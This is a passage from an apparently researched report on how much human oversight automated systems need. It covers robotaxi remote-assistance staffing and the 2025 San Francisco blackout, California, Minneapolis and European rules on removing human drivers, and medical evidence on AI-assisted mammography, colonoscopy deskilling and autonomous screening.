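| Tesla | Texas, California | American, held for three years | About 7½ hours of active work | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | American or Philippine | Nine-hour shifts, typically | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
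| Zoox | United States | Required | Not given | Worst case 333 ms |

Only Waymo gives a staff count. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, roughly 43 cars each. The actual number of cars each agent handles is different, because some cars are parked and some agents do specialised work such as dealing with crashes. About half the agents are in the Philippines. Waymo trains them in local American road rules and leaves emergencies to staff in the United States. The fleet has since grown to nearly 4,000 cars, according to Entrepreneur, so each agent now covers more cars unless Waymo has hired in proportion.

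Training and working conditions vary. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, and Waymo requires its agents to requalify every six months. May Mobility gives a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Agents who answer separate requests avoid some of the boredom of watching a road for hours, but if the car's proposals are nearly always right, they may become complacent and approve them after a glance. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and pressure to work faster could lead to more mistakes.

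No company told the senator how often its cars ask for help. Waymo also withheld the share of answers that change a car's plan, its operator-to-vehicle ratios, and information about any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part. It called these trade secrets. Motional said it had no such crashes or near misses. It also reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but this does not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

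Waymo says that its average request takes "a matter of seconds" to answer, but an average does not show how long the longest waits are, and those are the ones that block streets. TÜV SÜD, an outside firm, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. Waymo's summary of the audit covers training, daily operations and the definition of assistance, but does not mention whether the staff could cope with a surge in requests.

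Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate. Markey's office (2026) also announced a bill covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, network delay and reporting. If it passes, the reporting requirements would probably be the most useful part, because nobody outside the companies can judge a staffing level without knowing how many requests arrive and how long each one takes.

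### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose 3,000 cars each need one minute of help every two hours. Together they make 25 requests a minute, which keeps 25 people busy on average. If the cars need help independently of one another, then under a simple random model more than 40 people would be busy much less than 1% of the time, so a staff of 70 seems more than enough.

Now suppose a power cut darkens the traffic signals in one city, and 1,000 cars ask for help within ten minutes. The table leaves out routine requests from the other cars:

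| Situation | Requests in ten minutes | Minutes of help each | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 250 | 1 | 25 |
| Power cut | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Power cut with harder questions | 1,000 | 2 | 200 |
| Power cut, but nine cars in ten proceed without asking | 100 | 1 | 10 |

With 70 agents and one-minute answers, 300 cars are still waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them waits just over four minutes. Doubling the time per answer to two minutes leaves 650 cars waiting and more than quadruples the longest wait, to almost 19 minutes.

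The ratio of 43 cars to one agent is the same in every row. It works as a planning figure only if requests are independent, but cars that share software and a street grid can all have the same difficulty at once. Waiting also creates new requests, because a car stopped in its lane becomes an obstacle for the one behind, which may be another robotaxi.

A company can hire more people, keep a reserve on call, take cars off the road or make the cars request help less often. The last option is cheap but removes a safety check. If remote agents would have corrected the car in one of every 100 requests (an invented figure), removing 900 requests lets about nine wrong decisions through. Developers therefore need evidence that the cars decide well without help before reducing these requests.

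### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car would occasionally ask a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The company had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. During the blackout, the cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

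ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Other accounts give a figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars. That would have been about half of Waymo's national fleet, so some cars probably stopped more than once. Waymo's cars had roughly one long stoppage for every four or five dark signals they crossed, although some stoppages may have happened elsewhere.

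The same surge delayed help for the emergency services. The city's emergency director said her staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The county's transportation authority reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation (SFCTA, 2026).

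Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles, and first responders had to move two more, a company spokesman told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Suspending service earlier would have reduced the number of requests, probably faster than Waymo could have found more people to answer them.

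The order in which agents answered may also have mattered. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free the blocking cars first.

Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had also created a system for ranking urgent problems, trained its hotline staff further and improved its staffing for major incidents. It would not disclose how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic or how many extra people it had hired. The first change most directly addresses the cause of the surge, but the public cannot judge whether the others would be enough for a different emergency. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)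 that regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage phone networks and roads as well as traffic signals, so agents might be unable to reach the cars.

### The gridlock of 4 July

The next large failure, on 4 July 2026, had a different cause. More than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks, and traffic afterwards was so heavy that some drivers stuck behind Waymos waited more than three hours. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) describes a combination of traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures that left the Waymos with nowhere to go. Some stood so long that their batteries ran out.

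Estimates of how many cars were affected range from about a dozen to several dozen. KQED's article *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) says that more than 30 got stuck in the event's only parking area and that the gridlock trapped public shuttle buses. At one junction, a line of Waymos stood behind a disabled one instead of going round it, according to a local report cited in SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers behind them gradually realised the Waymos were not moving and overtook them one by one.

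Remote staff could have suggested a way around that disabled car, but they could not have recharged a battery or cleared a crowded street. Waymo sent roadside crews to remove some cars, and tow trucks took others. The company has not said how many requests its cars made that night or how long they waited, so remote support's role is unknown. The December remedy, which gave the cars information about power cuts, would not have helped much here.

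Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and said it was always looking for ways to cope better with major disruptions, but named no specific change. It also said it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had championed the technology, asked the state to set standards for such events. He wants companies to prove that they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with local agencies and handle surges in traffic, according to News Anyway (2026). The mayor cannot impose these tests himself because the state issues the permits.

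### Which duties can safely wait for a person

Remote staff can handle tasks that draw on human judgement and can wait a minute while the car is stopped somewhere safe. They can interpret an unusual road closure, suggest a route round a parked van, talk to passengers and police, and send a crew. A supervisor who sees requests piling up can also pause the whole fleet. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if they are overloaded, will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more people or transfer work to another centre. This is a sensible rule, and regulators could ask each company what workload triggers these steps.

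The car has to avoid collisions by itself, because a hazard can develop before a request for help reaches an operator. It also has to get out of the traffic lane when the connection fails or nobody answers. Several companies describe such a fallback, but in December many Waymos waited in the road instead. European rules on approving automated vehicles already require test scenarios in which the remote operator is absent. Developers could add a scenario in which the car's request waits ten minutes in a queue before an operator answers.

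The car should also handle situations that affect a whole district at once, even when each one seems easy for a person to resolve. For example, a remote agent can help one car at a dark traffic signal in seconds, but 70 agents cannot help a thousand cars at once. When a safety case relies on remote staff for a task, it should state how many cars might need that help at the same time, and how long and where the last one would wait.

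## Permits, stages and the humans the law requires

Companies choose how many remote staff to employ, but a regulator can refuse to let their cars run without a driver. The California DMV lets a company remove the driver in stages. Its rules, adopted in April 2026, specify the evidence required for each stage and the people who must be available once the driver's seat is empty.

### From a safety driver to paying passengers

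Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to run a robotaxi service in Sacramento must first test its cars away from traffic, in conditions as close as practicable to those of the planned service. It must prove that it can pay $5 million in damages. It must also describe its safety case to the DMV in detail, including how it searches for unknown hazards and investigates incidents.

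The company can then test on public roads with a safety driver, who must have held a licence for three years with no more than one violation point and no at-fault injury crash. A drink-driving conviction in the past ten years disqualifies an applicant. Training must include practice in recovering from hazardous situations.

These checks exclude people with poor records, but complacency affects careful drivers too. The sections on safety drivers limit working hours only for those in heavy trucks. They do not require a second person in the car or live monitoring of the driver's attention, which Uber introduced after the death in Tempe.

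Once the cars have driven 50,000 miles in automated mode, spread throughout the operational design domain (ODD), the company can apply to test them empty. It must certify that they meet the definition of Level 4 or 5. It must also report its mileage and the previous year's crashes, hard-braking events and system failures. It must notify local authorities in writing of where and when it will test, but it does not need their consent.

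Remote staff now do part of the safety driver's job. The company must continuously monitor its connection to each car, have a backup network, and explain what the car will do if the connection fails. Someone who knows the car's situation must answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, before this requirement took effect, a dispatcher waited 53 minutes.

A remote driver needs a permit from the DMV and a driving record as clean as a safety driver's. A remote assistant needs company training for each type of request and a valid driving licence, though the rules do not require an American one. The company decides how many assistants to have available and explains its method to the DMV.

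For commercial service, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles, this time without a driver, and a safety case covering deployment. The company must also report each time a car stopped in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve or drive it. Before this stage, the company can carry members of the public but cannot charge them. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

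In California, a Level 3 car must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before deployment, and its owner must then stay in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Heavy trucks, which the state previously barred from automated operation, need 500,000 miles at each of the two testing stages. Up to 400,000 of these can come from other states.

### How much 50,000 miles can show

Ten cars averaging 25 mph for eight hours a day would cover 50,000 miles in 25 days. At the 2013 rate of 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, human drivers would have a 91% chance of covering that distance without a crash. A fleet that crashed ten times as often would have a 39% chance. With 95% confidence, the zero-failure formula lets a clean record over 50,000 miles rule out only crash rates more than about 32 times the human rate.

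The rules set no maximum number of crashes or failures over the required mileage. The mileage ensures a minimum amount of local experience, which gives engineers a chance to discover a confusing junction or a badly marked tram line. It cannot establish that the cars are as safe as human drivers.

Most of the proof has to come from the safety case. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the DMV may consult outside experts when reviewing it. The department can also ask for more information, which lets officials demand more from a company with a weak argument. But without a numerical standard, outsiders cannot easily tell why one application succeeded and another failed.

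A company that wants to extend a commercial service to new conditions must normally drive another 25,000 miles there and use road tests or simulation to update its safety case. That distance is half the initial requirement, which gives the company some credit for its earlier record. This is reasonable in principle, but the right amount depends on how different the new conditions are. For example, adding a similar suburb may require less new evidence than adding snow.

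### Notices, emergency areas and the power to stop

When a driverless car runs a red light, police have no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, according to Assemblymember Ting's office (2024), which presented the notices as a source of data for adjusting permits. The number of notices will also depend on how many police are on the streets, so a fleet could receive more simply by operating where there are more officers.

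Emergency officials can order cars out of an area by sending the company the area's location and the expected duration of the emergency. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay away, but the rule sets no deadline for the last car to be gone. On 4 July, a company could have sent the instruction within seconds while its cars remained stuck in the crowd. However, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company could lose its permit or have it restricted if its cars violate such an order.

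The DMV can limit a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather in which it operates. These limits let the department address a particular danger, as when it barred Waymo from freeways, instead of ending the whole service, as it did with Cruise. They also make it easier to act early, because officials who can only shut a company down may wait until they are certain of the danger.

The rules define an "imminent hazard" as a condition that would present a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continued until an investigation was complete. The department can therefore act without finishing its investigation or waiting for an injury.

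### California's 2028 law on human support

Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, adds further duties from 1 July 2028. A lobbyist for California's cities argued that existing law did not require companies to send anyone to a stalled car, so local emergency crews could be left to deal with it (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*).

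The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California for the type of vehicle. These requirements do not apply to remote assistants, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines can continue their work as long as it counts as assistance.

The law's preamble states that anyone who controls a car remotely or provides "remote input" must be in the United States, to reduce delay. The binding section is narrower and covers only remote drivers, because delay is more dangerous when someone is driving remotely. This gives companies a reason to classify borderline tools as assistance rather than driving. Waymo's tool for making a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph could be hard to classify, because it makes the car move but uses fixed steering angles.

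The law also requires a company to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in its own planning. The company must have enough staff to respond immediately to every request, unless a wider telecommunications failure prevents this. An earthquake that brought down the phone network could therefore excuse it from answering.

Earlier versions of the bill set a fixed staffing ratio. The first required one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, and the California Legislature's *SB 1246* describes amendments that changed this to one for every five. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty under the first version and 600 under the second. Waymo reported roughly 70. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a ratio doesn't account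 for how often cars send requests for help.

That objection is sound. But the final law relies on companies' own estimates of their worst surges, and Waymo's preparations before the blackout show a company can be badly wrong. The DMV should ask for those estimates and compare them with past emergencies.

Companies must also provide local incident technicians, who go to the scene and have the authority and ability to move the car or have it towed. A company must send one immediately when a car blocks traffic or creates a hazard, or when an emergency official asks. An early draft required technicians to arrive within 10 minutes, and the May amendments changed this to 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. The final law instead requires the DMV to adopt guidelines by July 2028 on reasonable response times that account for location, traffic and fleet size.

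If a shared fault disables many cars, the company must immediately tell local authorities where they are. Some robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, so a technician cannot drive them away. Remote staff must be able to put these cars in neutral, move them as an official directs, or switch them off and keep them stationary. The DMV cannot allow companies to deploy a vehicle that fails this requirement.

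Cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to meet the dispatch duties, and up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes begin when an official requests a technician, which may be well after the car stops. If the official is stuck on hold, the company and the city may disagree about when the request was made. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, instead describes the 30 minutes as the time a car blocks responders.

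These penalties are small for a large company. Crews and first responders removed 64 Waymos during the blackout. If every one had obstructed an emergency for long enough to qualify, the maximum penalty would have been $640,000 in total. The reporting duty may have more effect. Companies must send the DMV records of response times, obstructions and fleetwide failures every quarter, and the department must publish summary figures for each company. Cities could use those figures to compare fleets, which they cannot do now.

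### Minneapolis and the driver's seat

While California was settling how people should support driverless cars, the Workers Drive Minneapolis ordinance would have required every driverless ride-hailing car in the city to carry a safety monitor with a driving licence and immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Companies would have had to pay monitors at least the minimum wage. According to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares*, no other American city had such a requirement.

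Robin Wonsley, the council member who helped write the proposed Minneapolis ordinance, said that unregulated robotaxis would create significant safety risks, disrupt traffic and displace thousands of workers, CBS News' *Proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require drivers in autonomous vehicles* reports. She wanted to protect the city's nearly 10,000 ride-hailing drivers, many of them immigrants. Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors* reports that the rule would not have taken effect until October 2027, to leave time for amendments. Wonsley denied that it was a ban and said it would keep ride-hailing and robotaxi companies "on a level playing field".

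Waymo called the ordinance "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles". Its cars could still have driven themselves with a monitor aboard, but the ordinance would have banned the driverless service that Waymo sells and made the company pay for a person in each car as well as for the automation. Waymo also pointed to nearly 500 road deaths in Minnesota in 2024, and to support from organisations representing blind people and people with epilepsy.

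The council passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 6 on 1 October 2026, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day. In a letter quoted in FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), he argued that it ignored practical matters such as emergency response, traffic enforcement and insurance. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports that the ordinance failed on 15 October, when seven members voted to override the veto and five voted against, two short of the nine votes needed.

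The safety case for a monitor is weakest for ordinary collisions. At Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a monitor who rode 25,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash about once every 60 years. Many of those crashes would be rear-end collisions that the monitor could not prevent. Experiments on drivers suggest that someone supervising such a reliable system would soon stop checking it closely. The reported terms of the ordinance included no training.

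A monitor would be much more useful when a car stalls, misreads a police officer's gesture or loses its connection. Someone in the driver's seat could have driven through a dark junction in San Francisco without waiting for a remote agent. California's technicians are meant to help in similar situations at much lower cost, but they have to travel to the car first and cannot stop it from passing a school bus.

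Wonsley's employment argument does not depend on this evidence, because even a perfect safety record would not preserve a driver's income. The ordinance set no mileage or crash rate at which a company could remove the monitor. After the veto, she said that if the override failed she would propose another measure focused on ride-hailing jobs. Neighbouring St Paul chose to study how driverless vehicles would affect safety, workers and people with disabilities before deciding on any rules, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*.

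California had the same argument about trucks. In 2023 its legislature passed a bill, by 105 votes to six, to keep a human in heavy driverless trucks. The industry called the bill a ban, but its author rejected that description. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and left the decision to the DMV, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). He vetoed a second such bill in 2024, according to Highways News' *California governor signs driverless vehicle bill*. Two years later, the DMV set the requirement of 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one.

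### Approval before sale or correction afterwards

The United States government does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, or obtain an exemption, as Justia's *California Code of Regulations* explains. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives. A company can therefore fit an automated driving system (ADS) to a car that meets the standards without showing the federal government that the system can, for example, recognise a child.

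Exemptions matter mainly for vehicles without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Under the limit Kalra discussed in her testimony, a manufacturer can introduce at most 2,500 such vehicles a year. These exemptions concern equipment, so companies with conventional cars do not need them, however large their fleets.

Federal regulators control driving behaviour mostly after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. A recall applies nationwide, unlike a California restriction, but someone must first identify a defect. Neither the voluntary federal guidance nor Senator Markey's bill on remote staff would require a general test of driving ability before sale.

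The European Union requires approval first. Under Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer submits its safety documentation to a national authority, which checks it and arranges tests. As adopted in 2022, the regulation suggests one death in ten million hours of operation as an acceptable level of risk. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the American rate of 2013. A manufacturer may justify a different measure.

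A manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving, or about 750 million miles, without a death to demonstrate that level with 95% confidence under the zero-failure formula. No manufacturer could do this before release, so the level serves as a target for the safety argument. Where an approved vehicle may offer a service remains largely a national decision.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving divides that decision between two authorities. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and an authority in the state where it will run approves the operating area. The state authority can therefore consider a difficult junction or a narrow street that the federal approval did not examine.

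German law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the vehicle remotely and authorise manoeuvres it proposes. If a delivery van blocks the lane, for example, the vehicle can propose crossing a solid line, and the supervisor can approve this. The supervisor does not have to steer or watch constantly. If the connection fails, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so the law does not rely on the supervisor to prevent sudden collisions.

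Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it as self-driving. The government's safety principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This resembles the later UN standard, and under both it is difficult to decide how such a driver would behave.

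Some authorised vehicles will need a "user-in-charge", who must be ready to take over when asked but is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. A car travelling without one will need a licensed operator responsible for it. Taxi-like services also need a permit, which the government can grant only if the local taxi licensing authority agrees. That gives local government more control than San Francisco or Minneapolis has had. In June 2025, the government said it would allow pilot services from spring 2026 and aimed to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027.

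| Jurisdiction | Proof before release | Required human | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety case; 50,000 miles at each testing stage for most cars | Safety driver at first, then remote support; on-site technicians from July 2028 | DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke permits |
| United States (federal) | Manufacturer certifies equipment; no general test of the ADS | None for driverless operation | NHTSA can investigate and require a recall |
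| European Union | Authority reviews safety documents and tests before approval | Depends on the vehicle and national rules | Authorities can restrict vehicles or withdraw approval |
| Germany | Approval of the vehicle and of its operating area | Technical supervisor | Authorities can withdraw approval; supervisor can switch off a vehicle |
| Great Britain, under the 2024 act | Test of safe and legal self-driving | User-in-charge or licensed operator, depending on the vehicle | Government can suspend or withdraw authorisation |
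| Minneapolis (vetoed) | No evidence would have removed the monitor | Monitor in the driver's seat | City licence; monitor could take control |

### When the human may leave

California most explicitly requires evidence before a company can remove the driver, because the company must complete each stage before applying for the next. Britain and the European Union also require proof, but they assess the vehicle's capabilities instead of setting a fixed distance for each stage. American federal law has no general rule requiring a person in the car and no test that a company must pass to remove one.

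Germany requires a supervisor and California requires remote staff, however good the driving record becomes. These rules are easier to defend than requiring a permanent monitor in the driver's seat. A fleet with an excellent crash record can still lose power outside a fire station or fail to understand a police officer. Someone has to be responsible for those cases, and one person can serve many cars if the company plans for surges in demand.

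A city can test whether monitors prevent crashes. It could require them for an initial period, have the company report every takeover, and ask independent engineers to determine which takeovers prevented harm. If monitors rarely helped, the city could end the requirement. If they often stopped cars from passing school buses or entering emergency scenes, the city would have good reason to keep them until the software improved. Protecting drivers' incomes is a separate aim, which a city could pursue by charging a fee on driverless trips to fund retraining or income support.

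If regulators require evidence before removing the human, they must also decide how much evidence to demand. A company whose system has an undiscovered fault could still pass both of California's testing stages with a persuasive document. The DMV can reduce this risk by allowing deployment only in stages, since its rules already let it restrict fleet size when public safety requires it.

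## Medicine and aviation: clinical trials, certification and the human check

Road regulators have to judge a driverless car largely from its developer's documents and the miles it has already driven. Medical researchers have a stronger method, which is to randomly assign patients to an examination with or without AI and count the diseases that doctors found and missed in each group. Aviation authorities seldom run trials of that kind, but they have certified life-critical software for decades. Recently they have also had to consider whether one of an airliner's two pilots could leave the cockpit.

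### When a doctor's check helps

Suppose software gives a yes-or-no answer about each scan and a doctor may overrule it. She improves the results only if she corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones. If the software is right with probability a, and she keeps a share k of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, the two together are right with probability

a × k + (1 − a) × c

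An invented doctor who keeps 90% of the right answers and corrects half of the wrong ones would have these results:

| Software alone | Software with the doctor's check |
|---|---|
| 60% right | 74% right |
| 90% right | 86% right |
| 99% right | 90% right |

The doctor's skill is the same in every row. As the software improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake, so her check does more harm than good once the software is right more than about 83% of the time.

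Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled over 100 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when humans were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments used older AI, and beating the better of the two is a demanding test. For a hospital that will not let software work alone, the relevant question is whether doctors do better with it than without it. On average, people in these experiments did better with AI than without it.

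Even that benefit can be small. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, a chatbot model that newer ones have since surpassed, scored 76%, and those with only their usual references scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so many doctors who had it evidently did not use its better answers. However, written cases are easier for a chatbot than real patients.

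Doctors can also trust software too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced were right 46% of the time and the least experienced 20%. They had no time limit, so time pressure alone cannot explain why people miss a machine's errors.

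The order in which radiologists and software assess a scan may matter. In Germany's breast-screening programme, some radiologists used software that warned them after they had judged a scan normal if it had rated the same scan highly suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) compared results for 463,094 women and found that screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with no increase in the number of women recalled for more tests. The warnings led to 204 of the diagnoses. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the analysis could not fully correct for.

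### One radiologist instead of two

A Swedish trial called MASAI avoided that problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial tested only whether most women could do without the second reader.

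The researchers' main measure was the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. Some grew after the screening, but others were already visible and were missed.

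| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) adds that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do.

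ecancer presents the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction, but that claim is too strong. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. With counts of that size, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 13, and the gap here was 11. A standard calculation leaves room for anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. HealthDay (2026) describes the result correctly as non-inferior, which means that the data ruled out an increase larger than a margin fixed in advance.

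Sensitivity improved by more than chance would easily explain. But the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. A later screening round would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused illness. Longer follow-up can distinguish between these two kinds. The result also comes from one country and one AI system.

The MASAI trial could produce a result within a few years because missed cancers are fairly common. At a rate of 1.76 per 1,000 women, about 93 missed cancers would occur among 53,000 women. By comparison, human drivers travel more than eight billion miles for every 93 road deaths.

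### Skill after months of assistance

A radiologist who reads alone is a useful check only as long as she can still find cancers herself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors lost skill in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen, and compared only the examinations that doctors performed without the software, before and after its introduction.

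In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI software was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News.

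The study cannot prove that the software caused the fall. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to months with or without it, and the patients or the workload could have changed at the same time. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for everything that might matter. The Decoder notes that the study involved a single AI system and only very experienced doctors, so it does not show what happens to trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

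It is also unclear what the doctors had lost. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk suspected over-reliance. A doctor used to a marker on the screen may search less carefully without it, even if she can still recognise an adenoma as well as ever. Regular sessions without AI would help restore the habit of searching, but lost knowledge would call for retraining. A hospital can find out cheaply by tracking each doctor's detection rate on days without the software.

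### A trial before the clinician leaves

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician reading the image. The device, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year.

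Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary-care sites. The developer finalized the software before the trial began. The clinics' own staff operated it after four hours of training, so the trial also tested whether ordinary clinic staff could take usable photographs. An independent centre then graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's answers.

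| Measure | Goal set beforehand | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of people with more than mild disease whom it referred | 85% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity: share of the others whom it did not refer | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |
| Share of people whose photographs it could grade | None | 96.1% (94.6% to 97.3%) |

The sensitivity met its goal, though the interval extends below 85%. If 1,000 people took the test and 100 of them had the disease, the software would refer 87 of those and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people without the disease. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the alternative, which for the many people with diabetes who skip their yearly visit to an eye specialist is no examination.

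This trial comes close to the proof that a driverless car's developer would like to have. It tested the software alone, operated by its intended users, against a better method than either the software or an ordinary doctor. The authorisation also had the equivalent of an operational design domain, since it covered adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease and one model of camera. When the software could not grade a photograph, it gave no answer. That does no immediate harm, but a car travelling at 50 km/h cannot safely do the same.

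### Utah removes the doctor in stages

In January 2026, Utah let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. The software cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs.

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the company's plan. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine, and the system compares it with a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any time. The doctors' routine checks shrink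 in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What the doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

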